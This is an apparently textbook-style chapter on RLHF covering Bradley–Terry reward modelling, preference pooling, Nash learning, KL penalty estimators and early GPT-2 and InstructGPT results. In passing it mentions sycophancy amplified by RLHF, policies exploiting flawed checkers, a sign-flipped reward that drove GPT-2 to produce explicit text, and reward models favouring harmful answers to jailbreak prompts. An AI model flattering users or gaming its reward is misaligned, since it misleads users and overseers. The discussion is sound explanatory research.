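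Test labels can also share the faults of the training labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's reward model agreed with the crowdworkers who had labeled its training data more often than Anthropic's researchers did. In a separate test, the model confidently preferred some impressive but misleading answers to honest admissions of ignorance. A similar problem arises when machines supply the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test is circular if the final judge belongs to the same model family as the judge that supplied the training rewards.

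High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 is a good predictor of how well a reward model performs when it only has to pick the best of several finished responses. In training with PPO, the result also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. If they didn't, the trained policy could be much worse, even when the reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark.

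## What the fitted reward means

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the rewards of two responses is the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller chooses one over the other. A difference of 0.69 means odds of two to one, and a difference of 2.20 means nine to one. The comparisons don't show how good either response is on its own, so a reward is not a grade.

### What comparisons determine

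Because the loss depends only on differences, we can add any amount $f(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to a prompt without changing a single predicted choice:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)$$

The shift can differ for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that such shifts also don't change the best policy under a KL penalty. In a policy gradient, a baseline computed for each prompt removes them.

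Comparing responses to the same prompt determines their rewards only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. This matters when someone compares rewards across prompts. A poem with a reward of 3 is not necessarily better than a proof with a reward of 2, and a filter that keeps every response above 2.5 may keep some because of their prompts' constants rather than their quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) suggests letting labellers compare responses to different prompts, which would fix the constants relative to one another.

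Unlike the zero point, the scale of the rewards is fixed by the fit, but it mixes the quality of the responses with the consistency of the labellers. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that separate the two by giving each labeller $j$ a reliability $\kappa_j$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(\kappa_j\,(r_1 - r_2)\bigr)$$

The standard fit sets every $\kappa_j$ to 1. If more careful labellers chose C over A nine times in ten instead of two times in three, the fitted gap would grow from 0.69 to 2.20, even though the responses were the same. The scale of the rewards affects training, because doubling all rewards doubles the gradient and halves the relative weight of a KL penalty.

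Reward differences are least certain between responses that nobody compared. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. Its 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. A response in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one comparison. Suppose labellers had compared C with A but had not compared either with B. The comparisons would put C's reward 0.69 above A's but would not constrain B's. If the network happened to put B's reward above C's, the policy gradient would favour the wrong answer, and no comparison in the data would contradict that ranking.

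The network fills such gaps by generalising from similar text. Sun and colleagues prove that its reward differences approach the true ones with more comparisons, if the true reward varies smoothly with the network's representation of the text and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. This gives some reassurance about responses that resemble the training data, but much less about unusual ones.

### Which differences the best policy needs

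Some errors in the reward are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes leave the set of best policies the same. A new reward $R_2$ has the same best policies as $R_1$ if and only if we can assign every state $s$ a number $\Psi(s)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

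for every action $a$, with equality exactly when $a$ is a best action under $R_1$. Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\Psi$ plays the part of the value function under the new reward.

When a whole response is one action, two reward functions have the same best policies if, and only if, they rank the same responses top for every prompt. For example, rewards of −50, 1.9 and 2 for responses A, B and C have the same best policy as rewards of 1, 0 and 2, which is to always give C. But if the policy is trained with a bonus for randomness, which is closely related to the KL penalty, the only change to the rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged is adding the same constant to every response to a prompt. This constant can differ between prompts.

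Comparisons can reveal how much better one response is than another, but only because people are inconsistent. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons with logistic noise determine the size of every reward difference between the trajectories that can occur. If labellers always chose the better response, their choices would reveal only the order. We would know that C beats A and A beats B, but not whether A is nearly as good as C or nearly as bad as B. In an uncertain environment, the right choice between a safe action that leads to A and a gamble between B and C depends on this. The result requires noise of exactly the logistic form. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) drops this assumption and describes a method that uses linear programming to find a reward from noiseless preferences.

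### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model is unnecessary because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same best response. They propose a simpler method that trains an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether that response won its comparison. The classifier's logit is the reward. They tested this method against the Bradley–Terry loss in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, and present it as a more flexible alternative.

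The argument holds when software generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. It is weaker for training with a policy gradient, which averages rewards and so depends on the sizes of the differences between them as well as their order. Suppose a reward model gives A, B and C rewards of 1.9, 0 and 2 instead of 1, 0 and 2. The order is still correct, but with the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gradient changes from $(0.05, -0.27, 0.22)$ to about $(0.28, -0.41, 0.13)$. The first step now raises the logit of the curt answer A more than that of the best answer C. Without a KL penalty, training could still end at C. With a penalty of weight 1, the best policy gives C 47% of the time under the original rewards and only 29% under the distorted ones.

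### The premises behind the fit

Reading the fitted reward as a measure of what is good for people takes five premises:

1. Each response to a prompt has one hidden value.
2. People's choices follow these values with logistic noise.
3. Preferences are transitive, so if C beats A and A beats B, then C beats B.
4. Comparisons from different people can be pooled as if one person had made them.
5. What people choose is what is good for them.

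The idea of one hidden value comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent preferences that obey a few axioms. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, objects that human preferences satisfy essentially none of these axioms. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how the choice is framed, and combine honesty, tone, length and other qualities. A labeller in a hurry may prefer the curt answer A and an hour later prefer C. The best reply is that, in practice, a policy has to trade these qualities off somehow, and a fitted number at least bases the trade-off on evidence. Lambert grants that reducing preferences to rewards made the problem tractable, but blames the reduction for many of the biases in RLHF. How much is lost probably depends on the task, with more lost for poems than for news summaries.

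The choice of the logistic function matters less than one might expect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the logistic as one of many functions that could turn a difference in reward into a probability. The logistic arises if each labeller judges a response by its true value plus an error from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. Normally distributed errors give a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. For C against B, the pair that nobody compared in the sky example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that C wins 85.7% of the time and Thurstone's model predicts 86.5%. The two models' predictions differ much only when choices are nearly unanimous. If A had beaten B and C had beaten A 99% of the time each, the predicted chance of B beating C would be about 1 in 10,000 under the Bradley–Terry model and 1 in 600,000 under Thurstone's.

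Transitivity is a stronger restriction. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three labellers then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No rewards can reproduce this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each labeller is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no such cycle. It also proves that with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one very quickly as the number of responses grows.

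This second theorem is less damaging than it sounds. It assumes that labellers draw their rankings at random, with better responses more likely to come early. The Bradley–Terry model would exactly fit the preferences of an unlimited population of such labellers, so these cycles come from chance disagreements in a limited panel. One cycle among thousands of mediocre responses also need not affect which response is best.

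Where lasting cycles exist, the fitted reward can be misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, a, b, c and d, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. When a or b is compared with c or d, the log-odds favour a and b on average, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives a and b a lower average reward than c and d.

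### Pooling people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Its answers could include information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

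Suppose that, for this prompt, response A leaves out the grants and response B explains them. Sixty per cent of labellers slightly prefer A, and forty per cent strongly prefer B.

| Group | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income students | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Low-income students | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and its fitted reward is $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ higher than B's. Training then moves the policy towards A, although B is worth almost twice as much on average. More comparisons of this kind would not help, because people would make the same choices if the majority felt strongly and the minority only slightly, and in that case A would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such choices.

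They also identify what the fit computes instead. With two responses it is a majority vote, and with more it is a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by how often voters place it above the others. The reason is the balance between predicted and observed wins that also gave the fitted rewards in the sky example. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the best fit satisfies, for every response $a$,

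$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_b p(a, b)$$

where $p(a, b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$, and a response counts as tying with itself. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when its average win rate is higher.

This has an odd consequence when there is also a response C, which explains the grants at tedious length. Higher-income students rank the responses A, B, C, and low-income students rank them B, C, A.

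| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but B now has the higher reward. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but 60% of people choose A. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, a Borda count can rank another response above one that beats every other response head to head. Here the result happens to agree with the average values, but if C had been a tedious version of A, A's lead would have grown.

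The fitted reward thus depends on which responses labellers compared, and in RLHF those responses depend on the policy that generated them. The fitted reward also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. If the higher-income students pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop to 40% and A would come first again.

The theorem assumes that each response's reward can be fitted freely and that labellers compare all pairs equally often. A real network shares its parameters across prompts and is trained on few pairs, so its rewards follow the Borda count only approximately. Still, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) correctly concludes that pooling does not recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends on how the pairs were sampled and on the loss.

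### When noise reveals strength of feeling

The grant example assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If they choose with logistic noise instead, people who feel strongly are more consistent, so the comparisons contain some information about strength of preference. If everyone has the same reliability $\kappa$, a person chooses A with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_A - u_B))$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are that person's values for the responses. With $\kappa = 1$, higher-income students choose A 52% of the time and low-income students choose B 73% of the time. A wins only 42% of all comparisons, and the pooled reward favours B. With $\kappa = 20$, A wins 53% and the pooled reward favours A, so more consistent labellers can produce a worse reward.

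Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\kappa/2$. With $\kappa = 10$, some population would get at most about a fifth of the best achievable average value. RLHF has a distortion of at least about $\kappa$ when nothing keeps the policy near the reference model. If training limits how far the policy can move from that model, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ or even be unbounded. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real groups of labellers come close to them.

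Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as the utility function of a "mythical" user. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also notes that the Bradley–Terry model may not describe a population even if it describes every individual exactly, because an average of logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve.

Pooling is easier to defend when people disagree by mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average value if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and that distribution has no unusual gaps. This fits labellers fairly well when they want the same thing from a summary and sometimes overlook a detail. Counting strength of feeling could let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. Any replacement will also have faults, because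 Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining individual rankings satisfies a few basic conditions of fairness together.

### Choice and benefit

Even if one person with stable, transitive preferences does all the labelling, they may choose what is bad for them. Lambert cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choices are not the same as preferences, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may pick the flattering answer while wishing they wanted the honest one, which is one source of the sycophancy that RLHF can produce. Labellers are also often paid to follow instructions, so their choices may reflect what they think the instructions require instead of what a user would want.

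Developers can narrow the gap between labellers' choices and wise ones by giving labellers more time, search engines and better instructions. These measures help when a labeller would choose differently after learning more, but they help less with career advice, because its results come long after the comparison. Developers can't measure the gap from the comparisons alone, because a reward model could predict every choice perfectly whether or not the choices were wise. Checking whether they were wise takes other evidence, such as what happened to people who followed the advice.

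### Separate rewards and distributions of rewards

Developers can handle disagreement by giving different people different rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun describe personalised models in which the weights on a response's features depend on information about the labeller. In the grant example, a model that took a student's family income as an input could give a high reward to B for one group and to A for the other. This requires enough comparisons from each group, and the deployed system needs information about which group a user belongs to. When a single answer must serve everyone, developers still have to decide whether to aim for the average, a particular group or a compromise that nobody strongly dislikes.

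Another approach needs no information about the labeller. The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues replaces the single reward with a probability distribution, which is wide for responses that divide people. Their simpler version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response and sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

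where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) develops the same general idea and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Anthropic's public comparisons. Labellers had judged half of these by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model was not given this information. The researchers counted how often the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response.

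| Reward model | Training comparisons | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average reward | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious reward | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious reward is the value that the predicted distribution exceeds 99% of the time, so it penalises responses on which the two standards conflict. The distribution's average did worse than the standard model, but the cautious reward more than halved the failures. It suits harmful requests better than the grant example, where a strict enough version would reject any response that either group dislikes.

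### Nash learning from human feedback

A more radical alternative is to stop giving each response its own reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the probability $P(y \text{ beats } y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent preference cycles, and with enough data its predictions do not depend on which other responses labellers compared.

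Without a reward to maximise, training needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$ is the probability that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use $\pi^*$, because neither can gain by switching policies. No other policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that adding a KL penalty for both players guarantees there is only one equilibrium, because each player's objective then has a single peak.

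The policy gradient carries over almost unchanged. The program draws $y$ from the policy and $y'$ from an opponent, and uses the predicted preference as the reward:

$$\left(P(y \text{ beats } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The baseline of one half is the probability that a response beats itself. The last term in the brackets is the KL penalty. In the main version, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

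Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Their best policy beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only against the fixed reference model won 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy, so the choice of training opponent mattered a great deal. They warn that comparing the two approaches isn't fair, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model, which may differ in quality.

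The equilibrium can also preserve variety. Munos and colleagues describe three responses and three types of people. Each type firmly prefers one response to another in one pair and is indifferent about the other pairs, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the three responses with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy trained to maximise the fitted Bradley–Terry reward would give the same response every time, and a small change in the population could change which response that is.

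Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about $\kappa/2$, the lowest possible when each person makes one comparison, even with a limit on how far the policy can move. Despite this better worst-case guarantee, Nash learning can give a worse result than a pooled reward in some cases. Liu, Long and colleagues show that without a KL penalty or ties, the equilibrium always gives the response that beats every other by a majority, if there is one. In the grant example with three responses, A beats both B and C 60% of the time. Nash learning would therefore always give A, and the low-income students would never hear about the grants, whereas the pooled reward fitted to the same choices favours B.

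## Training the policy on the learned reward

The policy gradient needs only a number for each sampled response, so a fitted reward model can supply its rewards directly. RLHF usually adds one more ingredient, a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. For one prompt, training then tries to raise

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

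where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It is large when the policy often produces responses that the reference model would rarely produce. It is measured in nats, which the weight $\beta$ converts into reward. A response that is $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses $\beta$ from its reward.

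Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty mainly to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. It also rewards randomness, which stops the policy from always giving the same response. In their style tasks, labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, GPT-2 produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily". Liu, Shi and Sun add that the penalty steadies learning when the reward model is noisy or wrong.

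### One training step

A complete step of RLHF goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several responses to each.
2. The reward model computes a reward for every response.
3. The policy and the reference model each compute the log-probability of every response, and the program subtracts $\beta$ times the difference from the reward.
4. The program subtracts a baseline, which gives the advantage.
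5. It multiplies each response's score vector by the advantage, averages the results and moves the parameters a short way in that direction.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives A, B and C their original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training has changed the policy's probabilities to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The rewards fitted to the seven comparisons are 1.10, 0 and 1.79. We sample four responses from the policy, and each response's baseline is the average penalised reward of the other three.

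| Response | Reward | Log-ratio | Penalised reward | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | −0.51 | 1.61 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| B | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.13 | −0.44 |
| C | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.13 | −0.44 |

The weighted score vectors average to about $(0.20, 0.03, -0.22)$, close to the exact gradient of $(0.18, 0.01, -0.19)$. The step makes C less likely, although C has the highest reward, because the policy already produces it three times as often as the reference model does. At the first step of training, the two models are identical, so the penalty has no effect.

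The penalised reward depends on $\theta$ because it contains $\log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient gains a second term, the average of $-\beta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This term is zero because the score vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero under the policy, so the program can treat the penalised reward as a fixed number when computing the gradient.

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so a program can also apply the penalty token by token. The reward model's output usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Lambert notes that PPO uses the per-token penalties to assign credit to individual tokens, while RLOO sums them into one penalty for the whole response. If the program takes several gradient steps on one batch, it also needs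 importance ratios and usually PPO's clipping.

### The best policy in closed form

Unlike the plain expected reward, the penalised objective has a best policy that we can write down:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

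$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy.

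In the example, $e^r$ is 3, 1 and 6 for the three responses. With $\beta = 1$, we multiply the reference probabilities by these numbers to get 1.5, 0.3 and 1.2, then divide by their sum, 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, we multiply the reference probabilities by their squares (9, 1 and 36) instead, then divide by the new sum, 12.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
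| Very large | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.025 | 0.6 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.79 | 1.61 |

Each further gain in reward requires more divergence than the one before. The first 0.17 nats of divergence raise the reward by 0.36, and the next 0.32 nats raise it by only 0.22. At the best policy, all responses have the same penalised reward, which is 1.10 for $\beta = 1$. All advantages are therefore zero, and the policy stops changing.

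The formula also shows how $\beta$ scales the effect of labellers' preferences. Under the best policy, the odds of C against A are the reference model's odds times $e^{(r_C - r_A)/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 1, this factor equals the Bradley–Terry odds that a labeller prefers C to A. Labellers chose C over A two to one, so training doubles C's odds against A when $\beta$ is 1 and quadruples them when $\beta$ is 0.5.

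The formula defines the best policy but gives no practical way to compute it for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over more responses than anyone can list. Ziegler and colleagues approximated the best policy's reward in a test with a known reward function and a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$. PPO fell well short of this optimum after 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, and came much closer with more training. The calculation took too much compute for large divergences, because the responses with the largest weights hardly ever appear among the reference model's samples.

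Some training programs replace the reference model with the current policy from time to time. Ackermann and colleagues show that if training reaches the best policy before each replacement, the rewards add up, and $k$ rounds are equivalent to one round with a weight of $\beta/k$. In the example, a second round with $\beta = 1$ that starts from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 ends at 0.375, 0.025 and 0.6, the same probabilities as a single round with $\beta = 0.5$. In their experiments the reward model's rewards followed this rule, but the true reward was significantly higher with replacements than with a smaller $\beta$. The closed form can't explain this difference, because it describes only where training ends. They attribute the gain to the path that training takes.

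### The penalty in the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates it automatically. GRPO's method usually produces the wrong gradient, even though the two look interchangeable.

Programs estimate the divergence from the sampled responses. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log-ratio itself, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies as InstructGPT's choice. K1 is right on average but can be negative for a particular response or token. John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO, popularised an alternative called K3 in a blog post:

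$$\text{K1} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \text{K3} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

K3 is also right on average, is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. For the policy in the training step above, K1 is −0.51, −1.10 and 1.10 for the three responses, and K3 is 0.16, 0.90 and 0.43. Averaged over responses sampled from the policy, both equal the true divergence of 0.40.

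However, a good estimate of a quantity does not always have a good gradient. The divergence depends on the policy through both the number computed for each response and how often each response appears. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect, as Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, while placing the estimate in the reward captures only the second. The table gives the resulting average gradients for the same policy. Training moves the logits in the opposite direction from the gradient, so a positive entry lowers the corresponding logit.

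| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | (−0.27, −0.15, 0.42), the true gradient |
| K1 | Loss | (0, 0, 0) |
| K3 | Reward | (−0.07, 0.05, 0.02) |
| K3 | Loss | (−0.20, −0.20, 0.40) |

Differentiating K1 gives the score vector, which averages to zero, so K1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. K3 in the reward pulls C back only weakly and makes B even rarer, although the policy already produces B less often than the reference model does. K3 in the loss gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi_\theta)$. The two K3 rows add up to the true gradient, so using K3 in both places would also be correct.

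The reversed divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalises the policy for giving low probability to responses the reference model often produces. With $\beta = 0.5$, training with K3 in the loss would settle at probabilities of about 0.29, 0.08 and 0.63, and the wrong answer B would appear three times as often as under the intended objective. Tang and Munos call this a bug, and found such code in popular open-source projects and in GRPO's published pseudocode. They add that a loss applied token by token leaves out each token's effect on the divergence at later tokens.

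The practical effect of this depends on the setting. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with a small penalty, K3 in the loss and the true gradient gave about the same reward at a given divergence. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policy has barely moved. When they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the divergence alone, the true gradient reduced the divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

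*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. K1 in the loss made many runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, but K1 in the reward gave better models. With $\beta = 0.05$, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training problems for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The penalty weights were at least 50 times as large as Tang and Munos's 0.001, which may explain why the choice mattered more. The rewards came from an answer checker, so the size of the advantage may differ with a learned reward model.

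One way to repair the gradient is to use K2, which is half the squared log-ratio. K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its derivative is the log-ratio times the score vector, and the average of that product is the true gradient. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies language models that do not write from left to right, K2 was the only one of the three estimates that gave stable training when used in the loss. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that needs fewer samples because it averages over possible next tokens instead of relying on the one drawn.

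*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) revises DeepSeek's earlier method by multiplying K3 by the importance ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the text. Differentiating the ratio adds the term that was missing from each token's gradient. The report explains that the earlier method caused problems because the derivative of K3 contains the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which has no upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.1 under the reference model and 0.0001 under the policy gets a weight of 1,000, and a few such tokens can dominate an update.

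### Recipes without the penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models leave out the penalty. Lambert links this to the move from learned rewards to automatic checks. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Shah and colleagues also got better results with smaller weights for both stable methods.

Dropping the penalty makes sense when a program scores answers by comparing them with a known solution, because the program is as reliable for unusual text as for ordinary text. The penalty is more useful with a learned reward model, which may score text inaccurately when the policy strays far from the reference model. The case for dropping it is also weaker when a checker has exploitable flaws, because the policy can then find them more easily.

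The penalty can also stabilize training when the sampler's weights lag behind the trainer's, a benefit unrelated to the quality of the reward. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle with a sampler that lagged far behind. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, even at a weight of 0.005. They cite earlier work in which regularly replacing the reference model closed the performance gap between training with and without the penalty.

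### Style and summaries with GPT-2

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied nearly all of these methods to a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Each run sampled 2 million responses, while labellers made at most 60,000 choices, so almost all of the feedback came from the reward model.

The style tasks needed few labels. Labellers preferred the continuations of a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to those of the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. Labellers also preferred the policy trained on their own choices to one trained on an existing classifier of positive and negative product reviews 77% of the time.

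Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different divergences, which made them hard to compare. The researchers therefore set a target divergence and let the program adjust $\beta$, raising it by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. The target for happy continuations was 10 nats. Spread over 24 tokens, this makes a typical sampled token about one and a half times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

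The summarization results were more ambiguous. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the policy's summaries 55% of the time for Reddit and 60% for news. The policy copied whole sentences from the source in 71% of its Reddit summaries and 98% of its news summaries. This copying kept most of the summaries truthful. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 for Reddit and 29 for news were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate the references.

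In one run, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training maximised what labellers disliked. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy stayed close to natural language. Because labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They later suggested giving labellers a way to halt a run, like the cord that workers can pull to stop a Toyota production line.

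The closed form shows why the output was fluent. With a flipped reward and a working penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-r/\beta}$. In the example with $\beta = 1$, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07. The penalty keeps responses plausible whatever the reward, so fluent output is not evidence that the reward is correct.

### InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to train InstructGPT on many kinds of requests. They took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, removing personal information and using no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. Nearly half the requests asked for a piece of writing, about an eighth were open questions, and about a ninth asked for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

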